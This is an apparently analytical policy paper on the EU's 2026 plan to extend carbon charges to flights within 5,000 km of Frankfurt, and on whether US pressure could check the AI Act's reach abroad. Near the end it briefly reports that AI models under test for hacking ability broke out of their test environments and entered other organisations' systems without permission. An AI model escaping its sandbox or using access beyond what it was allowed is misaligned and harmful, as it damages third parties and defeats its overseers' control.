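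CORSIA failed both parts of the test, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). A senior official had described covering every departing flight as "one of the options", Lecca (2026) reports in *UN rejects EU carbon pricing for flights to Middle East*. After meeting opposition to that, the Commission instead proposed that from 2029 the EU ETS cover flights from the EEA to airports no more than 5,000 km from "the largest aerodrome in the geographical centre of the Union". The preamble does not name the airport, but the law firm Clifford Chance's guide *EU ETS Phase V* (2026) identifies it as Frankfurt.

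The circle covers Turkey, North Africa and most of the Middle East, including the big transfer airports at Istanbul, Dubai and Doha. It leaves out the United States, China, India, Brazil and Japan.

| Flight | Original rule | Rule in 2026 | Proposal for 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris to Rome | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frankfurt to Dubai | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dubai to Frankfurt | Yes | No | No |
| Frankfurt to New York | Yes | No | No |

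The proposal would also cover business jets flying to or from the EEA. Most are now exempt because their operators make few flights or emit little. The Commission would replace these exemptions with a single, lower emissions threshold and draw up a list of aircraft that count as business jets. *U.S.-EU Aviation Carbon Price Battle Ahead*, from the Washington think tank American Action Forum, says the radius does not limit this part of the plan. A private jet from New York to Paris could therefore owe allowances for the whole crossing, even if an airliner on the same route owed none.

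For airliners, the plan is narrower than the original rule because it charges only for departures. If Turkey adopted an identical rule, it would charge for the flight from Istanbul to Frankfurt and the EU would charge for the flight back. Under full scope, both could have charged in full for the same flight. But the EU would still count all the fuel burned on a flight to Dubai, including the part burned over other countries. It has not returned to the 2013 proposal, which would have stopped the charge at the edge of European airspace.

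Airlines would get some of the money back. The Commission promises €15 billion between 2029 and 2040 to support cleaner fuels and aircraft, compared with €1.5 billion over eight years under the current rules. All departing flights would qualify, so an airline could receive help with cleaner fuel for a flight to New York for which it had paid nothing into the scheme.

The wider coverage would last four years and depend on a new assessment of CORSIA in 2032. If CORSIA proves "ambitious, efficient and successful", the EU ETS would return to roughly its present scope. If not, the Commission may consider extending it to all departing flights.

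### Who objected

ICAO responded on the day of the proposal, saying that the extension would be inconsistent with CORSIA's objective, could charge airlines twice for the same emissions, and might fragment global efforts. The deduction is a fairly good answer to the worry about double charging, provided that the official prices used to calculate it match what airlines pay for credits. ICAO also argues that CORSIA is "the only global market-based measure" for international aviation's CO2. That is true, but it does not by itself rule out a regional scheme like the EU's. The governments and airlines that object want CORSIA to be the only market-based measure of any kind.

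GreenAir News reports that the airlines' trade body, IATA, accused the EU of "repeating an historic error" and reviving an approach "discredited over a decade ago". European airports also objected. ACI EUROPE's *Revised EU ETS aviation proposal heads in the wrong direction* (2026) warns of "an expanding patchwork of regional measures". The US transportation department said it was "deeply concerned" and would take "appropriate steps as needed", even though the plan does not cover airline flights to the United States.

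Environmental groups thought the plan was too small. Transport & Environment (T&E) estimated that the extension would cover about 21 million tonnes of CO2 and leave 47% of European aviation emissions unpriced. T&E's *What the 2026 ETS review means for transport* still accepts it as "a pragmatic first step", but asks for all departing flights to be covered from 2028. Aoife O'Leary, head of the campaign group Opportunity Green, said the Commission had "given in to bullies" and pointed out that the plan includes North Africa, which has relatively little traffic with Europe, but leaves out the longest routes.

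At an ICAO meeting in Montreal in November 2026, Saudi Arabia, supported by Kuwait, Qatar and Egypt, urged governments to back CORSIA as the only emissions scheme for international aviation. Qatar also asked ICAO to study how the EU's plan would affect CORSIA. Several European countries disagreed with both proposals, according to Lampert. The opposition was led by countries that the new plan would affect directly, rather than by the largest powers, as in 2011.

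### The exemption runs out first

The Parliament and the member states must both approve the plan, and no position from either had been reported by early December 2026. The Parliament's lead negotiator, the German member Peter Liese, has previously opposed covering all departing flights. The EU institutions aim to agree on the wider review in the first quarter of 2027.

The current exemption expires on 31 December 2026, before the new coverage would begin. Unless another law extends the exemption, the original coverage of intercontinental flights returns in law the next day, including for American and Chinese airlines. The Commission's preamble says the new coverage should apply "from 2029 rather than 2027", which implies that the Commission wants the exemption to continue until then. But a proposal cannot extend the exemption until the Parliament and the member states adopt it.

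A short gap in the exemption would not necessarily cost airlines anything, because allowances for 2027 flights are not due until September 2028. The EU adopted the original suspension just as late. Still, an expired exemption would put pressure on the negotiators. If they failed to agree by the payment date, the EU would have to enforce the law at full scope or openly decline to enforce it.

### Why 5,000 kilometres?

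The Commission explains the radius by "hub leakage", in which passengers avoid the charge by changing planes outside Europe. At present, the fare from Lyon to Singapore through Frankfurt includes a carbon charge for the leg to Frankfurt, while the fare through Dubai includes none. Charging for flights to Dubai removes that advantage. Charging for long-haul flights as well would create a new one, because a passenger from Frankfurt to Singapore could change at Istanbul and pay only for the first leg. So there is an economic case for covering nearby hubs and leaving out distant destinations.

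Leakage only partly explains why the plan leaves out New York and Beijing. If it were the main reason, the decision to include them later would depend on whether leakage had eased, but the Commission has tied that decision to how well CORSIA performs. In *EU expands aviation carbon market as doubts grow over global emissions rules*, de Briant (2026) writes that the Commission limited the plan's reach to avoid a repeat of the American and Chinese backlash of 2012. T&E, which supports the plan, also says that leaving out American and Chinese airports lowers the risk of retaliation.

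The carbon charge on long routes would also be much higher now. On the San Francisco to London flight, it might have been €1.28 per passenger in 2012, but it would be €60 with allowances at €75 each and none given free. American or Chinese opposition to full coverage, which was mainly a matter of principle in 2012, would now also be about money.

The result is hard to defend as a response to CORSIA's failings. China, India and Brazil are among the main reasons CORSIA covers too few emissions, yet flights to all three stay exempt. Flights to Turkey, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates would be charged, although all four joined the voluntary phases. The Gulf states also have a commercial grievance, because the rule favours European hubs over theirs even though it treats all airlines on a given route alike. A passenger flying non-stop from Frankfurt to Singapore would pay no carbon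 charge, while one who changed in Dubai would pay for most of the leg to Dubai.

Fear of the largest powers probably determined which flights the plan left out, and the concern about hubs helped the Commission justify leaving them out. The plan would still make airlines pay for whole flights beyond Europe for the first time and keep open the option of covering the rest after 2032. Whether it survives depends partly on how much pressure the Gulf states and Turkey can apply. Emirates, Qatar Airways and Turkish Airlines all buy Airbus planes, so their governments could hold up Airbus orders, as China did in 2012.

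## Whether the AI Act could be checked in the same way

The aviation case suggests an argument about the AI Act:

1. The EU had a market that foreign airlines needed and a favourable ruling from its own highest court.
2. Foreign governments still made it retreat by threatening costs elsewhere, such as lost aircraft orders.
3. The AI Act also binds foreign companies, and the most important of these have a powerful home state.
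4. The Act therefore reaches those companies only as far as their home states tolerate it.

Few authors, if any, have applied the aviation case to AI in this way. Vihma and van Asselt came close when they warned that the retreat could leave the EU "vulnerable to pressure in other areas of regulation". Carbon Market Watch's *Defending EU sovereignty and values in response to US trade pressure* urges the EU not to give way again, but it is about aviation.

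Writers on the AI Act's influence abroad have usually looked to precedents other than the airline carbon charge. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), written while the Act was still a proposal, draws on the cases of data protection, product liability and product safety. The EU kept its rules in all three, so they offer little evidence about when it backs down.

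### Whom the AI Act binds

Article 2 of the AI Act covers any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers providers and users outside the EU if their AI system's output is used in the EU. If an American recruitment firm ranks candidates with its own software and sends the ranking to an employer in Lyon, the Act applies to the firm even though the software runs only on servers in the United States.

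Like the aviation rule, the AI Act is a territorial extension, because a sale or use in the EU triggers duties that partly concern work done abroad. A company that sells subscriptions to Europeans has at least as strong a link to the EU as an airline that lands there. The link is weaker when only an AI system's output reaches the EU. Elcano Royal Institute's *Brussels power, not Brussels overreach* argues that the EU's law on companies' supply chains invites retaliation because it goes beyond a "defensible EU nexus". Foreign governments could make the same objection to the AI Act's clause on output.

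General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have their own chapter in the AI Act. EU legislators added it during the negotiations, according to CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a think-tank report whose supporters included Amazon and Microsoft. Providers must document their models, share information with companies that build on them, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider of such a model must also test it, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

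### Reach and spread

The argument above concerns whom the Act binds (its reach), not how far companies choose to apply it elsewhere (its spread). Only the last of Bradford's five conditions for the Brussels effect concerns spread. The first four allow the EU to regulate foreign companies: a large market, the capacity to enforce rules, a preference for strict rules, and "inelastic" targets, which cannot move away to escape them. Those companies will apply the EU rule worldwide only if their conduct or production is also hard to divide between markets.

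| Condition | Aviation rule | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Large market | Met: few long-haul airlines could give up Europe | Mostly met, though companies can withhold some products |
| Regulatory capacity | Weak: national agencies had to fine foreign airlines | Stronger for general-purpose models, which the Commission supervises itself |
| Strict rules | Met: it charged for the whole flight | Met: CERRE calls it the furthest-reaching AI law in the world |
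| Inelastic targets | Mostly met, though some passengers can change planes outside Europe | Mostly met: users stay in Europe, and training a model abroad does not avoid the duties |
| Indivisible conduct | Met within a flight, but not across routes | Varies by duty |

Bradford used the aviation rule as an example of indivisible conduct, but her reasons show only that a single flight is hard to divide. An airline could not limit its payment to the part of a flight in European airspace. She considered a stopover on an Atlantic island, which would shorten the leg that counted but make the flight less attractive to passengers. The airline could still pay for its flights from San Francisco to London and pay nothing for those from San Francisco to Tokyo. At most, a more efficient aircraft bought because of the charge might later save fuel on other routes.

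Airlines therefore had little reason to spread the rule, whatever their governments did. The EU's hopes of spreading it depended on other states copying it. The EU's retreat in 2012 shows a limit on its reach, but it is little evidence of whether companies will apply EU rules elsewhere when that is cheaper than running two systems.

Some AI duties are much harder to confine to Europe. If a developer leaves certain books out of the training data to comply with EU copyright law, the model lacks them everywhere. A second model for other markets would require another round of training. Siegmann and Anderljung use the term "early forking" for changing a basic feature early on and then having to maintain two versions in parallel. Safety testing is similar, since a company that finds and fixes a dangerous fault has little reason to release the faulty version in the United States.

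Companies can easily limit other duties to Europe. They can report incidents only to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and show labels on AI-generated images only to users in Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung saw a modest chance that even labels would spread beyond Europe, because removing them elsewhere might look dishonest. Companies can also keep a product out of Europe. The Centre for European Reform's *If the "Brussels effect" fades in tech markets* (2025) reports that technology companies were increasingly withholding new services from Europeans and blaming EU laws.

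The AI Act duties most likely to spread beyond the EU also give foreign governments the most reason to object, because they change products that those governments' own citizens use. The aviation rule, by contrast, did not cover flights between other continents.

### Is the AI Act spreading?

Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* reports that some EU policymakers saw a worldwide standard as a critical goal of the Act. In another early assessment, Brookings expected a more limited effect, mainly on high-risk AI in products and human services and on systems that interact with people.

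Later sceptics point to changes in the market and in politics. Mok argues in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* that many countries now want their own models, trained on their own languages and cultures, while the United States and China compete through subsidies and export controls. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, thinks AI's risks are too uncertain for one regulator to settle the rules for everyone. He expects governments to try different approaches and borrow from one another, and he finds the AI Act procedural and open-ended.

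Defenders have some newer evidence in a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies, cited in a 2026 Brussels Times opinion article, *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* Nearly half of the companies that mention the Act in their disclosures are headquartered outside the EU, more of them in the United States than in any other country. This shows that foreign companies take the law seriously. But a company that sells in Europe has reason to mention the Act even if it changes nothing elsewhere, so the figure is better evidence that the Act reaches foreign companies than that its standards are spreading beyond the EU.

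Some opponents also think the effect is real. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) lists the AI Act among the EU laws that increasingly shape rules abroad and calls the result "regulatory imperialism". Neither side has yet shown how many companies follow the Act where they do not have to.

### What the United States can threaten

American pressure on the EU's digital rules has so far centred on laws other than the AI Act. In July 2026 US lawmakers urged President Trump to open a trade investigation into the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms treat competitors, and the Digital Services Act, which covers illegal content and other risks online (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*).

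On 23 July the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. The next day Trump said he would open an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US government impose tariffs when it finds that a foreign policy unfairly burdens American business. CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* reports that he accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. He has also threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries that plan new taxes on digital services, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.

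A trade specialist quoted in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* (冯, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, points out that such tariffs could hit European exporters with no connection to technology. China's threat to Airbus worked in the same way. A carmaker or wine producer facing tariffs would have good reason to ask its government to restrain the Commission, and tariffs could hurt many more companies than the delayed aircraft orders did.

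The United States may also be able to put pressure on Europe in a way it could not in 2012, by threatening to restrict access to chips or advanced models. Europe builds its own aircraft, but CERRE finds it "severely lacking" in parts of the AI supply chain, such as semiconductors. Such restrictions would, however, lose American companies European sales. The 2012 aviation law allowed Washington to forbid American airlines to comply with the EU's rules, whereas the tariff threats do not forbid American companies to comply. A ban on complying with the AI Act could force a company to choose between breaking American law and leaving the European market.

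But threats do not always work. Bradford notes that the EU kept its ban on hormone-treated beef after losing a case at the World Trade Organization, and put up with American retaliation. In 2001 it blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, although American authorities had approved the deal. A US official conceded afterwards that "we have no power to change EU law". The fine on Google shows that the Commission was still willing to act against a large American company in 2026.

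The EU probably held firm in these cases, but not in aviation, partly because it had support at home. The AI Act has critics within Europe, as the aviation rule did. Mok reports complaints, especially from France and Germany, that the Act burdens start-ups and smaller companies. American pressure against it would therefore have support within Europe.

AI also has no counterpart to ICAO, where opponents of the carbon charge outvoted the EU and where talks gave the EU a reason to suspend it. According to Mok, China has proposed that the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, take a leading role in AI standards, while the Trump administration has shown little interest in international cooperation on AI. Crum notes that the United States and Britain declined to sign the statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, which China and all EU members supported. Opponents of the AI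 Act therefore have no obvious place to outvote the EU, but the EU would find it harder to present a retreat as a step towards a global agreement.

### The charge on shipping

Foreign opposition does not always defeat EU rules that reach abroad. In 2023 the EU extended its carbon price, the EU ETS, to shipping, including voyages to other continents. *Market-Based Measures for International Aviation and Shipping* (Dominioni and Efthymiou, 2025) explains that the scheme covers all emissions from voyages between EU ports and half of those from voyages between an EU port and one elsewhere.

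The EU phased the charge in, so shipping companies owed allowances for 40% of covered emissions in 2024, 70% in 2025 and all of them from 2026. A company whose ship emits 1,000 tonnes of CO2 between Shanghai and Rotterdam would owe 200 allowances for a voyage in 2024, 350 for one in 2025 and 500 for one in 2026. Shipping companies get no free allowances. To stop them from shortening the voyage that counts, the EU disregards stops at certain container ports within 300 nautical miles of the EU.

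Dominioni and Efthymiou find that the shipping rule met less resistance than the aviation rule, and think timing was a critical reason. By 2023 the Paris Agreement had committed developing countries as well as rich ones to act on climate change, and the UN's shipping agency, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), had adopted a strategy for cutting emissions. The rule's design may also have helped. It charges for half of each voyage, so the country at the other end could apply the same rule to the other half without charging twice. Governments also had no obvious target for retaliation like Airbus.

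The present shipping charge largely avoided foreign resistance, so it is not a clear victory over foreign pressure, and a wider charge could meet that resistance. If the IMO fails to adopt a comparable global price on emissions, the EU is to consider charging for more than half of each voyage when it reviews the rule in 2028. E&E News' *Trump's shadow looms over EU aviation emissions plan* reports that Trump "blew up global efforts" to cut shipping emissions, and that there are fears in Brussels he would do the same to a charge on long-haul flights.

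Still, the shipping case shows that the EU can regulate conduct far from its shores if it times its rules well and limits their scope. The EU charges for only 50% of the emissions from voyages between EU and non-EU ports. The AI Act has no equivalent, and a company cannot divide the testing of a model between Europe and the United States in this way, although regulators could agree to accept each other's tests.

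### The AI Act postponement

The EU has already delayed part of the AI Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, and the Parliament and the member states agreed on them in early May 2026. The delay gives companies more time to meet the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. Those duties were due to apply from August 2026.

One reason was that companies are supposed to show they comply by following technical standards, and the standards were late. European businesses and politicians had also complained about the Act. CERRE says these criticisms found "a powerful outlet" in a 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, which called for rolling the Act back to help innovation. Crum says American pressure and similar signals from within Europe together led the Commission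 to consider a pause.

The EU's choice of which AI Act duties to delay suggests that American pressure was not the main cause. It delayed the high-risk rules, which affect many European companies that build AI into their products or use it in their work. The rules for general-purpose models fall mostly on a few large American developers, yet the Commission gained its powers to enforce them on schedule. In aviation, the EU exempted intercontinental flights and kept charging for flights within Europe. If American pressure had been the main cause of the AI Act delay, one would expect similar relief for American model developers.

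The United States could still have influenced the decision. Large American companies also sell high-risk systems, and the Commission may have hoped that a delay would calm relations with Washington. But late standards and European complaints can explain the delay on their own, while the EU's retreat on aviation is hard to explain without foreign threats.

### The investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI

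Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €40 billion could be fined €1.2 billion. The Commission can impose these fines without relying on national agencies.

The Commission may soon use these powers against two American developers. During the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI models being tested for hacking ability had broken out of their test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. The AI Office asked both companies for more information in October, according to Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month (Cyprus News Agency,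 *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI*, 2026). The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies two days later, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers already dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, and the companies could argue in their defence that the incidents happened during such testing. The Commission could answer that a provider with a model already on the EU market must manage that model's risks, including those that appear in later tests. Much may depend on whether the models involved were already on the EU market at the time.

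EU legislators expressly included the hours of flight before a landing in the aviation rule, but in the AI Act they excluded at least some of the work that precedes a model's release. If the companies win on this point, the EU's own drafting, rather than American pressure, will have limited the Act's reach.
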